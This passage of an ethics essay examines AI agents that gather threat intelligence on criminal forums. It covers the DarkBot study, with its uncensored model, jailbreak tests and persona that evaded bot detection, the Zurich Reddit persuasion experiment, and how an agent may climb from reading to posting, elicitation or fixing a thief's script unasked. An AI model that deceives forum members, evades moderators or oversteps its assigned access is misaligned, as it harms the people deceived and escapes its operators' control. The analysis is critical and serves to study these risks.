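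Martin and Christin argue that collection by itself adds no risk for buyers, sellers or operators, because it only copies what they have already disclosed. Analysis can add risk, because researchers have estimated individual vendors' sales accurately enough that the figures might support a prosecution. Martin and Christin respond that police could do the same analysis, and point out that prosecutors in the trial of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, hired an expert to add up the site's transactions.

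The claim that academic analysis adds nothing to what police could do alone is weaker than it looks. Police officers had asked Martin for information about these markets, and Martin declined because of a commitment not to help disrupt the online drug trade. If the claim were true, the officers would have had little reason to ask and Martin would have had little reason to refuse.

Martin and Christin's argument about terms of service is better. A court would probably not enforce a contract with a market whose whole business is illegal, although it might enforce the terms of a site where only some of the trade is illegal. They had not seen a market that explicitly banned crawlers, but some used technical barriers that imply a ban. Since copying does no harm in their view and society gains from understanding the markets, they conclude that breaking such terms is not unethical, even by using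 several accounts.

The whole argument assumes that copying does no harm, but the paper's own best example puts this in doubt. A seller, "Susie Dealer", posts her phone number by mistake and removes it five minutes later, but a crawler saves the page in between. If the researcher publishes the copy, Susie might go to prison, and even without an arrest the exposure could cause her considerable stress.

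Martin and Christin use the example to argue against sharing raw copies. It also shows that a collector's copy can contain material that is no longer public. Others may obtain that copy without the collector's agreement, by hacking or by court order. Martin and Christin knew of no police seizure of such research data, but the US Department of Homeland Security had demanded data about a drug-market discussion forum on Reddit. Collection alone therefore carries a small but real risk, which grows the longer the collector keeps the copy.

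### What forum members can expect

Most of what people write on a criminal forum may have nothing to do with crime. CrimeBB held 39.4 million posts from Hackforums, its largest source. Only 15% of them were on the hacking boards, while 32% were in a general category called "Common" and 11% were about gaming. Another 24% were on the marketplace boards, where some of what is for sale is legal. CrimeBB also includes Kernelmode, a site for malware analysts and other researchers, which Pastrana and colleagues say is not an underground forum. Kühn and colleagues found that about five of the 18 dark web forums they charted prohibited hacking or illegal content.

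These members can hardly expect strangers not to read their posts. They wrote on a board that anyone can join, often knowing that police and security firms read it. Pastrana and colleagues cite Décary-Hétu and Aldridge, who think a community's norms should determine what counts as private. By that standard, an open forum with libertarian principles is public. The standard is hard to apply, however, because members of the same site disagree about its norms, as Martin and Christin observed when drug-market users argued over whether to cooperate with researchers.

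Someone who posts under a pseudonym accepts an audience but objects to being identified. The criminologists' rule on consent allows researchers to read posts without asking, even if the posters would prefer no audience, as long as the researchers do not try to identify them.

This also applies to members who commit crimes, at least at first, because the agent cannot know who they are before it reads. Once a seller offers stolen records, the bank has a reason to look more closely at that seller, but not to read what other members write about games or their health.

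### The bank's ladder

On its second night, the agent finds more to collect in the seller's thread, but each further page requires a little more of the agent. The table shows how the three tests apply to each step the agent could take.

| Step | Does it communicate? | Does it change what others do? | Does the site allow this way in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a public page | No | No | Yes |
| Register an account | Only with the site's software | Hardly; one more name on the member list | Yes, if anyone may join |
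| Pass a CAPTCHA | Only with the site's software | No | Not for a program |
| Post a reply to unlock hidden text | Yes | Yes; the thread looks busier and moves up | Yes, the site asks for it |
| Accept an invitation | Yes, with the inviter | Yes; a member vouches for the newcomer | Formally, but under a false belief |
| Read a private message sent to the agent's account | No, unless it answers | Not by reading, though the account drew the message | Yes |
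| Read private messages between other members | No | No | No |

Registering an account is the first step that isn't trivial, because it may require an invented name. Kühn and colleagues created accounts with free email addresses when a site required one, but never posted or paid. They defended this by citing Christin, who had argued in an earlier study of Silk Road that anyone could register and that the researchers had not compromised the site.

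CAPTCHAs raise a problem for agents that they did not raise for human researchers. Christin considered it ethical to give a crawler a session cookie that carries it past the CAPTCHA, since the site offers cookies to its visitors. But in that case a human had solved the puzzle. If an agent solves it, a program has passed a test meant to admit only humans, and Christin's defence no longer applies. It is also unclear whether a CAPTCHA is one of the access rules that people may not circumvent under *hiQ*.

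Observation stops being passive when the agent replies. About a quarter of the forums that Kühn and colleagues analysed required some interaction beyond registration, such as solving a challenge or writing posts. One of them, CryptBB, required a solved challenge and three public posts before it showed more, and replying there could reveal hidden text. Forums usually list threads by their latest post, so even a one-word "thanks" from the agent would push the offer of the bank's own customer records back to the top of the board, where more buyers would see it. The access test doesn't cover this effect, because the agent is doing what the site asks.

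Joining a group by invitation takes the agent further from passive observation, because whoever invites it has to believe its invented identity and may lose standing if the truth comes out. The restricted group is also likely to be private by Martin and Christin's criteria. The Department of Justice says the computer-fraud statute may apply if administrators set specific requirements for entry, and an invitation could well be one.

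The communication test is not enough on its own. An agent could read other members' private messages without communicating with anyone, yet this is the most intrusive act in the table. The agent could only do it with a stolen login, an exploit or a leaked database. The bank may read a message that a seller sends to the agent's own account, but it should then ask what the account did to attract the message.

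An agent that stays on the lower steps can miss information. On the AlphaBay market, for example, a new user could see only two of the four products listed in one category. Some forums charge for entry, which raises the separate problem of paying criminals. Kühn and colleagues conclude that so much of the dark web requires interaction that it is difficult to treat as an open source. The bank may therefore read for weeks without learning whether the seller has the other records, and it should not conclude from this that the seller lacks them.

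### Why an agent may climb unasked

The bank told its agent to "find out" whether customers' records are for sale, but didn't say how. A line on the forum page reads "Reply to see the full list". For an agent that chooses each step by how much it advances the goal, the hidden list is the most relevant thing on the forum, and a short reply is the easiest way to get it. None of the steps looks like a change of method, so an agent that has already registered and solved a puzzle has little reason to see a reply as one.

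The next step also appears on the page as an instruction, and the agent may follow it. This can happen without anyone planting a malicious prompt, because every visitor to the forum sees the same instruction.

The agent still has a browser, although the bank has removed its two special functions for registration and messages and believes that this switched both off. On an ordinary forum, replying and searching both mean typing text in a box and clicking a button, so an agent that can search the forum can probably post on it too.

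Crawlers avoid this problem mainly for technical rather than ethical reasons, because they need a person to get them past access controls. CrimeBot needed someone to register, log in, and investigate when a forum banned an account. THREAT/crawl relies on its user to solve any CAPTCHA it encounters during training. Each of these steps gave someone a chance to ask whether the project should go further. A capable agent doesn't need this help, which removes those chances to reconsider.

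This prediction is based on how agents work in general, and a particular model may well behave better. Its developers may have trained it to ask before posting under a false name, or it may infer from the bank's setup that it should only read. The bank could test this cheaply by building a copy of a forum with a hidden list, sending the agent in a hundred times with the same one-sentence goal, and counting how often it replies. It should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

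### Linking posts to one person

The agent could also learn more about the seller without leaving the lowest step. The average member in the Hackforums data had written 70 posts, and different posts may mention the weather, an exam or a football club. Some forum profiles also show a birth date, local time and the hours a member has spent online. These details are harmless alone but together might identify somebody. A language model can search one member's history for such clues in minutes and then go on to the next member, while a human analyst would need days for each.

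This is still passive by the three tests. The agent reads pages it is allowed to read and links the facts elsewhere, so nobody on the forum receives a message or notices a change. One could object that the members published every fact the agent used.

They did not publish the conclusion, though. *CrimeBB* and similar projects justify reading without consent on the condition that researchers do not try to identify individuals, and linking breaks that condition even if every page was public. Similarly, Kühn and colleagues did not share their data because someone could combine it with other data to re-identify people. *How to Throw the Race*, a paper on research with online data, points out that espionage, targeted advertising and security research can all involve collecting data anonymously without contacting the people concerned. Avoiding contact is therefore not enough to make research acceptable.

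It is better to treat reading a board as passive and to require a separate justification for linking what is found there. Otherwise an operator could compile a dossier under the light rules meant for reading. Classifying reading as active too would be wrong, and would put CrimeBB in the same category as a private detective's file.

Linking accounts can also be mistaken, which harms someone uninvolved. Pastrana and colleagues found about 8,300 Hackforums usernames that also appeared on a forum for game cheats, and 171 that appeared on Kernelmode. Members of criminal forums often keep one name across sites to preserve their reputation, but some of the matches may be coincidences. The 171 names made up 12% of Kernelmode's members, and some may belong to malware analysts who were watching Hackforums for work. Even if 95% of the 8,300 matches were correct, the other 415 would attribute one person's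 posts to someone else.

How much linking the bank can justify depends on what it wants to know. To judge whether the seller is likely to have the other records, the agent can read all of the alias's posts and buyer ratings on that forum, since traders expect strangers to check their reputation. Searching other sites for the same alias is harder to defend, and the agent should report any match as a guess. The seller's legal name would not tell the bank which customers to warn, so the agent has no reason to look for it. If the bank wants an arrest, it can give the police the thread and the alias.

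## False identities and questions put by agents

In its report to the bank on the third morning, the agent proposes asking the seller how old the stolen records are. The matching program has shown that the seller has real customers' records, but not when the thief took them. The agent has already drafted a question that an interested buyer might ask.

Sending it would be elicitation, getting people to disclose information by talking to them, usually without telling them why. It would also require a persona, an invented identity under which a researcher or agent appears on a site. The bank's forum account already has an invented name, but until now nobody has had to believe anything about the person behind it.

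### Asking, soliciting and entrapping

Unlike passive observation, elicitation produces answers that would not otherwise exist. It therefore fails the communication test immediately and the influence test as soon as somebody replies.

Elicitation also differs from solicitation, the crime of asking another person to commit a specific crime, but the wording of the two can be very similar. The question "How old are these records?" is about a theft that has already happened, while "Can you get newer ones?" might prompt the seller to break into the bank's systems again. An agent that looks for the most informative question could easily move from the first to the second, because both answers would tell the bank something about the thief's access.

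In United States law, entrapment is a defence for someone whom government agents induced to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. A bank acting on its own cannot normally entrap anyone in this legal sense, and a seller who is advertising 40,000 records is already inclined to sell them. The moral concern behind the rule still applies to private operators, because an agent posing as an eager buyer could persuade a hesitant member to go through with a first sale.

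The Department of Justice regards general questions about illegal activity as only a marginal legal risk. Someone who does not intend to use the answers for a crime is unlikely to commit one by asking. But the risk rises substantially if a post appears to solicit a crime. Few federal statutes punish soliciting a computer crime, but many state laws might, and a request can also lead to charges of conspiracy or aiding the crime.

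A criminal investigation is the more likely problem, since police watch the same forums and the bank's persona would look like any other customer for stolen data. The Department advises collectors to write down their plans beforehand, keep records of what they did, and consider telling the FBI or the Secret Service in advance. An agent makes record-keeping easy because its log can include every message. But if the agent writes its own messages, the log will also show everything it said while posing as a criminal, and the bank will have to explain why nobody read the messages before the agent sent them.

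### How DarkBot works

The most direct evidence on whether agents can do this comes from DarkBot, which Bossi and colleagues built at the Politecnico di Milano and the company BV TECH. They know of no earlier multi-agent system that held recurring conversations on criminal forums to gather threat intelligence, though chatbots such as ScamChatBot had talked to scammers on social media. They built DarkBot because the most useful discussions have been moving to private places, leaving less for passive collectors to read.

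DarkBot consists of eleven language-model agents, each with a narrow task. Two read a new thread and decide whether it is relevant and permitted. Another lists the attack methods that members mention, using MITRE ATT&CK. This public catalogue groups more than 200 attack techniques under 14 tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as getting into a network. A planning agent then chooses a tactic to ask about, or ends the conversation if none looks promising. Four agents write the question, fit it to the forum's style and review it, and a filter decides whether it may be sent. When somebody replies, two more agents check whether the reply answers the question and whether it contains an accusation of being a bot or an attempt to manipulate the model. If it contains either, the conversation ends.

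The planning agent scores each tactic on the evidence already in the thread (30%), the chance of a reply (25%), the fit with the catalogue (20%), the value of the likely answer (15%), and the smoothness of the conversation (10%). The score does not include harm to the person who answers or to anyone else, so other parts of the system have to address it.

The models themselves do little to prevent it. Ordinary models often refuse to discuss malware, so several of DarkBot's eleven agents, including the one that writes the questions, use a version of Google's Gemma model modified to remove its refusals. However, the team ran all the agents on its own machines, so DarkBot itself did not send forum members' words to a model provider.

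### Results in simulated threads

Bossi and colleagues first tested DarkBot on 100 old threads from the CrimeBB collection. They gave DarkBot only the first post in each thread. A separate language model had the rest of the thread and played the other members, releasing an original reply only when DarkBot asked directly for the information in it.

The first posts mentioned 32.3% of the attack techniques in the full threads, and DarkBot's questions raised this to 72.8%. A single agent with the same instructions in one long prompt reached 51.4%. DarkBot asked 928 questions to find 159 new techniques, or roughly six for each.

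The test shows that DarkBot can work out what to ask. It is much weaker evidence of whether real people would answer truthfully, because the simulated members never lied, became suspicious or left.

### Results on live forums

In a controlled live test, the team wrote 20 discussion topics and posted each in identical words on two forums, BlackHatWorld on the ordinary web and Dread on the dark web. DarkBot joined only one thread in each pair. Over seven days, other members posted 90 messages in DarkBot's threads and 84 in the threads without it. They mentioned tools, techniques, targets, defences and similar items 223 times in DarkBot's threads and 154 times in the others.

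Bossi and colleagues report a mean gain of 3.85 items per pair, but their printed totals imply 3.45, since (223 − 154) / 20 = 3.45. The discrepancy is only eight items across the 20 pairs, but it matters because the reported 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 7.38 items. If the whole interval moved down by 0.40, it would just include zero.

Even the higher figure is a modest gain, and an item may not be a useful warning. The most common type of item was a defence that attackers have to get around, and naming a website's login check would count.

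In a wider trial, DarkBot chose threads that other people had started. It held 104 conversations and posted 213 messages on four forums. Nobody banned it, no moderator intervened, and no member accused it of being a bot. A commercial detector of AI-written text gave its messages lower scores, on average, than those of other members. This comparison required sending members' posts to an outside company.

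This does not prove that the members believed in the persona. On Dread, members did not reply to DarkBot's questions in 41 of the 57 conversations, and some may have stayed silent because they suspected a bot or a police officer. Researchers also helped DarkBot by solving Dread's CAPTCHAs by hand and monitoring the live conversations.

Some of the answers were useful. One member reported trying a technique for disabling security software that had been public for only a month, so defenders learned that people were already experimenting with it. Another used Google's Gemini model to solve audio CAPTCHAs and create GitHub accounts in bulk, and the team reported this to both companies. In the printed exchange, however, this member volunteered the main fact in reply to the team's opening post, before DarkBot had written anything, and DarkBot's questions added only technical details.

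### What the filters stop

The team tested DarkBot's safeguards on 470 dark web texts before sending it to live forums. DarkBot accepted 91.5% of the texts about hacking. It also accepted five texts about weapons, pornography or violence. The last filter blocked DarkBot's question for one of these, and the team judged the other four questions harmless.

The team also tried 845 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The agent that checks replies caught 92.8% of them by itself, and in three staged conversations the full system answered none. The filter on outgoing messages blocked 89.6% of 347 harmful questions, but only 85.6% after another agent rewrote them in forum slang. Most of those that got through were mild, such as how to tattoo oneself. Bossi and colleagues estimate that the two safeguards would fail together about 1% of the time, which assumes that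 they fail independently.

The jailbreaks came from public collections, so most had nothing to do with the conversation, and DarkBot could pass by ignoring off-topic messages. Bossi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the design might do better.

A larger gap is in the subjects the filters cover. They sensibly exclude drugs, weapons, pornography and medical information, among others, but this does not help with a conversation about stolen data. The agent that writes the questions is instructed not to encourage specific actions, but one of the printed conversations shows that this instruction may rule out very little.

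In that conversation, a seller on Dread offered nearly 30,000 identity records from an American credit-repair company at $5 each. DarkBot praised the price, said it was always looking for good records, and asked which documents they included and how recent the newest were. The seller answered that the database was still open and new records came in every day. DarkBot then asked whether more such companies would be breached in the coming months.

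The bank's agent proposes to do almost exactly this, and the example shows why asking is both useful and troubling. A company that learns a thief still has access can shut the thief out, and the team's rules require the researchers to report active breaches to those concerned. But the records were for sale to anyone, and DarkBot had added one more apparent customer. The researchers watching saw no reason to step in, so the rules seem to have allowed it.

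### DarkBot's ethics statement

The study's review was thorough for the field. The university's privacy and data protection officers approved the handling of data, and its ethics committee questioned the team at a hearing before giving permission. DarkBot stayed out of forums that required payment, an invitation or proof of affiliation, and it downloaded no files. The team replaced usernames with hashes and promised to delete the raw data after analysis.

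Nobody on the forums consented to the study. Bossi and colleagues argue that asking each member was impractical and would have spoiled the experiment, which tested whether DarkBot could pass as human. Instead, the university in Milan put a general privacy notice on its website. The notice may help to satisfy data protection law, but it could hardly inform the participants, because members of Dread who did not know about the study had no reason to look for it.

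The statement also relies on ethical guidelines for observational research in public online spaces, but these do not fit a system that addresses people. Researchers who only read can argue that they do not affect anyone, which is a large part of why they may proceed without consent. DarkBot's stated objective is to maximise the new intelligence in members' messages after it joins a thread, so it succeeds to the extent that it changes what people write.

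Bossi and colleagues also write that the study does not attempt to "identify, contact, or profile individual users". They may mean only private contact, since DarkBot publicly replied to individual members throughout. But even private contact was not entirely excluded. DarkBot did not take part in private chats, yet the researchers later read the private messages that its accounts had received, some of which contained Telegram names and a chat address. The senders thought they were continuing a conversation with another member.

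The statement's most doubtful claim is that the deception was limited to hiding that DarkBot is automated. In the printed conversations, DarkBot also posed as a buyer of identity records and told a member who had trouble logging in to eBay that it used the same tools. These are false claims about what the speaker does and wants. An ethics committee could reasonably approve hiding the automation and still object to posing as a buyer.

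### Whether BlackHatWorld's members are criminals

Deceiving people on a criminal forum is easier to justify if they are criminals, but many members of BlackHatWorld probably are not. Bossi and colleagues describe its discussions as centred on services, technical advice and search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear higher in search results). Tricks for doing this often break Google's rules without breaking any law.

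In the wider trial, BlackHatWorld's members gave 112 answers to DarkBot's questions and members of Dread, the other main forum, gave 42, although the conversations on Dread were generally more relevant to threat intelligence. *The Menlo Report* warns, in its principle of justice, against burdening people because they are easy to reach, which includes those who readily answer a stranger.

DarkBot chose its threads for relevance, so some of the BlackHatWorld members it spoke to may have been discussing fraud. Forum membership shows very little, which is a reason to judge whether deception is justified by the thread and the person. Someone who advertises stolen records has invited strangers to ask about them, but nothing justifies lying to a member who only asks how search rankings work.

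### The case for deceiving people without consent

Defenders of covert questioning can point out that it would not work if sellers were warned, because a seller who knew that a bank was asking would refuse to answer or make something up. Members of these forums also deal with strangers under false names every day and often assume that police are among them, so another invented identity changes little. Above all, the deception protects people whose data was stolen, and a customer whose savings are at risk has a stronger claim to protection than a thief has to honest conversation.

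Forum members may expect lies without accepting them, which weakens the point about expectations. Members who expect liars also don't necessarily expect a machine that can question hundreds of people at once. If every security firm ran such an agent, members might spend much of their time answering machines, and some may do so already. On BlackHatWorld, ordinary members' posts got an average AI-detection score of 27.58%, which Bossi and colleagues think may reflect automation or writing help. The "human" replies DarkBot received may therefore include some from other programs.

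Protecting victims is a much better reason for deception, but it justifies deceiving only the people who threaten them. It could justify misleading the seller of the bank's records about who is asking, but not misleading the other members in the thread. It also applies poorly to DarkBot's controlled test, in which the team opened the discussions itself and no particular victim needed help. The justification for that test is the value of the research, so the test needs the safeguards that ethics boards expect when researchers deceive people.

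The justification a lie needs also depends on what the other person will do because of it. A seller who wrongly thinks a question comes from a human will probably act no differently, but one who wrongly thinks a buyer is waiting may hold the records for that buyer or steal more.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich applied a similar argument to people who were not suspected of anything. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, to test how persuasive a language model would be. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), they found the model three to six times more successful than humans at changing views.

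Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team began with 34 accounts, and that Reddit silently hid the posts of 21 within two weeks. The remaining 13 accounts brought the total to about 1,700 comments. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another language model guessed members' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories so that the comments could target them personally.

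The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know that someone may be trying to persuade them, and that only an unannounced test resembles what a malicious actor would do. They reviewed every comment by hand and told the moderators about the test afterwards. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators reported that the researchers had switched from the approved arguments about values to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

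The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it formally warned the principal investigator. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish and apologised. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, according to the university, the lead researcher had left before the study began.

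Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, saw the main wrong as breaking the rules on which a community had built its trust. In Ho's report, the Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou accepts that high social value can justify deception, but stresses that consent underpins respect for persons. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research rejects the idea that good public intentions excuse researchers from their duties to participants.

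DarkBot's questions were less intrusive. It did not try to change anyone's convictions or invent a history of abuse, and its team filtered out medical matters. But Sprumont's objection still partly applies. Bossi and colleagues report that moderators on the forums they studied were suspending openly automated accounts at the time, and take this as evidence that DarkBot had evaded active enforcement. The suspensions are equally evidence that the moderators did not want bots there.

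### Tests for research without consent

The bioethicist Samia Hurst, whom Horizons interviewed about the Reddit case, said that before allowing research without consent, she would check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the expected knowledge justifies waiving consent. Researchers should explain themselves to participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever is responsible for the community.

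DarkBot's results on these tests are mixed. Many members talk to pseudonymous strangers about hacking as part of daily life, but an admission that DarkBot draws out could help convict someone, which is more than an everyday risk. The team had no method other than a live trial to find out whether real people would answer. The findings are useful for deciding whether to deploy such systems, but the figure of 3.45 or 3.85 items, which is uncertain, is not a strong reason to repeat the study.

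After the trial, the team could easily have posted a note in each thread explaining what it had done. This would have alerted other members to the presence of agents, but publishing the paper does that too.

Permission is the hardest of Hurst's tests to apply. She compares the Reddit moderators to a school's administrators, who protect the people in their care. That comparison does not fit a criminal market's administrator who takes a cut of each sale, and warning such a person would endanger the victims. BlackHatWorld's moderators are closer to Reddit's. The team could have asked them for permission and, if they refused, run the study elsewhere.

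### When sellers start checking for agents

Criminals have their own reasons to find out whom they are talking to. In scambaiting, defenders pose as victims to make scammers reveal their bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), Satyam, Siadati and colleagues model a scammer who starts with an estimate of the chance that the other party is an agent and revises it after every message. Scammers reveal the details that defenders want only late in the conversation, so an agent has to avoid suspicion until then.

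A scammer who drops a real victim loses a payment, while one who trusts an agent may lose the account that receives the payments. In a simplified example with invented figures, a genuine buyer brings a seller of stolen data $500, and exposure to an agent costs the seller $4,500. Answering is worthwhile only while the chance of an agent is below 500 / (500 + 4,500), or 10%. Suppose the seller initially puts that chance at 5%, and agents are twice as likely as buyers to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the estimate to 9.5%, and the seller still answers. A second, if independent of the first, raises it to about 17%, and the seller stops.

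In the simulations by Satyam and colleagues, scamming stops being profitable once agents make up a large enough share of the apparent victims. If both sides improve at the same pace, the defenders end up with the advantage under the model's basic assumptions. No field data yet supports this prediction. It may also apply poorly to forums, because a scammer must reveal an account to be paid, while a seller of data can complete a sale without explaining how the theft happened.

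Screening also makes the ethical problem worse over time. Once plain questions arouse suspicion, an agent has to give a more detailed cover story or prove itself another way, which on a criminal forum usually means making a payment or committing a crime. Sellers may also shut out real newcomers. This is welcome when those newcomers would have bought stolen data, but on a mixed forum some only want advice.

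### The duty to disclose an AI in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is a more immediate obstacle for a bank in the European Union. It requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but that exception does not cover a persona that has to pass as human to work.

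The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law passed shortly before that date, postponed other parts of the Act and, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), some specific duties under Article 50. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the August date for the transparency duties did not change.

In the Act, the "provider" is whoever is responsible for the finished system, which need not be the company that supplies the language model. The definition in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* includes any body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank built the agent for its own use, so it is probably the provider, although "under its own name" is an odd way to describe the use of a covert agent.

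Article 50 makes an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, with safeguards for other people's rights. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) describes this as an exception for law enforcement purposes. *Concerning Law Enforcement Exemptions in Draft AI Act Transparency Guidelines*, a critic's response to an earlier draft, warns that security companies might also benefit from the Act's crime exceptions. A bank would have difficulty relying on the Article 50 exception, because being free to investigate a theft from its own customers does not mean that a law authorises it to use a covert AI system.

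According to *EU Guidelines for Article 50 of the AI Act* (2026), a blog post on the draft guidelines, the Act exempts systems used solely for scientific research, but Article 50 applies once someone uses them for anything else. DarkBot's trial was therefore probably exempt, and at least one of its conversations took place in about October 2025, before Article 50 applied. Neither point would exempt a bank that installed the same software to watch for its own records.

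As a result, a human analyst in Europe may ask a question under an invented name, but the bank's agent may not ask the same question without disclosing that it is an AI. The distinction makes some sense, even though the seller deserves little protection, because a person can deceive only so many people in a day and has to read a thread before replying. If the agent drafts the question and the analyst decides whether to send it, the bank can fairly argue that the AI is not interacting directly with anyone. That argument would fail if the analyst approved drafts without reading them.

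### Whether the bank should ask

The bank can find out how old the records are without asking. The matching program kept the internal customer numbers for the 183 rows that matched, so an employee can look up when those customers opened their accounts. The newest account is five weeks old, so the thief must have copied at least that record within the past five weeks.

This is also better evidence than the seller could give. Fresh records sell for more, so sellers have an incentive to call old ones new. Bossi and colleagues treat the Dread seller's claim of live access as confirmation, but that seller had the same incentive. The agent's proposed question would fail Hurst's test that there be no alternative, so the analyst should delete it.

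The lookup does not show how the records left the bank. The security team should assume that the thief still has access and has to search for the leak whatever the seller says, but a hint from the seller could shorten the search by days. This is a better reason to write to the seller, because the bank needs the information to protect its customers and cannot get it quickly from its own files.

The post invites buyers to write privately, and a private message would avoid the attention that a public reply would draw to the offer. DarkBot's team kept it out of private chats because members know that public posts are visible to everyone. That reason matters less here, since the seller has asked strangers to write and the bank would contact nobody else.

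The analyst removes the agent's remarks about being a keen buyer and asks the seller only where the records came from. The question is about a theft that has already happened, and it does not offer money or request more data. It is still deceptive, because the seller will assume the stranger is a customer, but the bank does not have to make a false promise as well.

The seller replies that the records came through a contractor whose login still works, and offers to say more if the stranger first helps fix a script that keeps failing.

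## What counts as helping a crime, and when silence does

The seller has not said what the failing script does. It may be the program that copies customers' records out through the contractor's login. If so, its failure is protecting the customers whose records the thief has not yet taken. A language model could probably repair it in a minute. An agent that judges each step by its goal would treat the repair as a small favour in return for the answer the bank wants.

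It would also be facilitation, which means making a crime easier, more likely or more profitable, intentionally or not. Its seriousness depends on how much the help contributes and what the helper knows and intends. In American criminal law, a tiny contribution is enough for a conviction, but only if the helper intended the crime. In ethics, a helper with no bad intention may still be to blame, and the size of the contribution matters a great deal.

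### Aiding, abetting and conspiring

In *Rosemond v. United States*, the main American case on intention, Kagan (2014) wrote for the Supreme Court that a helper is guilty of aiding and abetting only if they take an active step to further the crime and intend to facilitate it. During a marijuana sale, a buyer had punched a seller and fled with the drugs, and someone on the sellers' side had fired several shots. It was unclear whether Justus Rosemond was the shooter, so prosecutors also argued that he had helped whoever was.

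The step can be very small, because under the common law "every little bit helps", and it need only advance one part of the crime. The intention must cover the whole crime charged, which for Rosemond was an armed drug sale. However, someone who actively joins a scheme knowing what it involves counts as intending it, even if they would have preferred a different plan, as long as they knew early enough to walk away. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling because the trial judge had not explained this timing requirement to the jury.

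The Department of Justice relies on *Rosemond* in an example close to the bank's case. A practitioner gives forum members technical advice about malware, knowing that it will help them break into a network, and they do so. The Department says the practitioner could be guilty even without intending to help with that particular crime. This standard is looser than the one in *Rosemond*, where intending to advance some other crime is not usually enough. A practitioner who knew about the planned break-in could still be guilty under *Rosemond*, because knowingly taking part counts as intention. The case is weaker against someone who corrects a line of code without knowing what it is for.

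Rosemond took part in the drug deal himself, but other people help a crime only incidentally. After Mexico sued seven American gun makers over guns that dealers had sold to traffickers, Kagan (2025), writing for the Court in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, explained that ordinary business that sometimes assists crime is unlikely to be aiding and abetting. She contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy that sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical physician bought, and used high-pressure methods to sell more. The Court reached a comparable result in copyright law in March 2026. Crouch (2026) reports in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* that an internet provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing copyright.

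These rulings protect businesses that offer the same thing to everyone. A collector who repairs one seller's script is doing custom work for someone who has just described a theft, so the pharmacy is the closer comparison.

Conspiracy requires even less action, because the core of the crime is the agreement. The general federal statute also requires that someone in the group, not necessarily the person charged, do something to carry out the plan. The conspiracy provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not. A collector who only pretends to agree has not conspired, but the Department warns that investigators will judge intention partly from circumstances. Language models tend to be agreeable, and if the bank's agent tells a thief "sure, I'm in", the log could be used as evidence that the agreement was real.

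The Department's practical rule is to avoid giving forum members any "true, accurate, or useful information" that could advance a crime. Sending a repair that doesn't work is a poor idea, even though the rule read literally would allow it, because the model might fix the script by accident or break it in a way that damages the contractor's computers. The analyst should ignore the request. The bank already has the useful part of the seller's message, that a contractor's login still works, and the security team suspends every contractor's login that afternoon.

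### Complicity without a shared purpose

The doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin have developed a moral account of helping in which the helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. It began with an incident in a war-torn country, which Hugo Slim retells in a 2013 review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. After a medical talk, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her answer might have protected his victims from infection, but she wondered whether it made her complicit in his rapes.

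Lepora (2017) and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. It comes in degrees and may be the best option available. Oskar Schindler, for example, was complicit in the Nazi war effort, but he also saved more than a thousand Jews. On this view, complicit people have to justify what they did, and some of them can.

Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, includes their formula for a helper's blame:

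blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing to someone else's act, and knew that act was wrong. B is how bad that act is. C is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was, how directly it led to the wrong, and whether the helper could undo it. S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

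Suppose that stealing more customer records has a badness of 0.8 on an invented scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who freely and knowingly repairs the script (R = 1, C = 0.5) but hopes the theft will fail (S = 0) gets a score of 0.4. If the analyst only explains an error message (C = 0.05), the score is 0.04. Nobody could measure these quantities, but the example shows how the account differs from the law. A good purpose removes only the second half of the formula, so an analyst who wanted only intelligence is still partly to blame. An American jury would ask whether the analyst had knowingly joined the theft, and the size of the contribution would hardly matter.

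The two approaches can also recommend different actions. Suppose a forum member who plans to extort companies asks which internet addresses belong to hospitals so that he can avoid them. An accurate answer might save lives, so Lepora and Goodin's account could justify it as the lesser evil. The Department's rule forbids it because it is useful information. The rule is better here, because a less scrupulous member could use the same list to attack hospitals, and an agent cannot tell which of the two is asking. Slim expects some readers to find Lepora and Goodin's account too liberal. That worry is greater for agents, because a language model can produce a plausible lesser-evil argument for almost any answer, in every conversation.

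### Help that nobody meant to give

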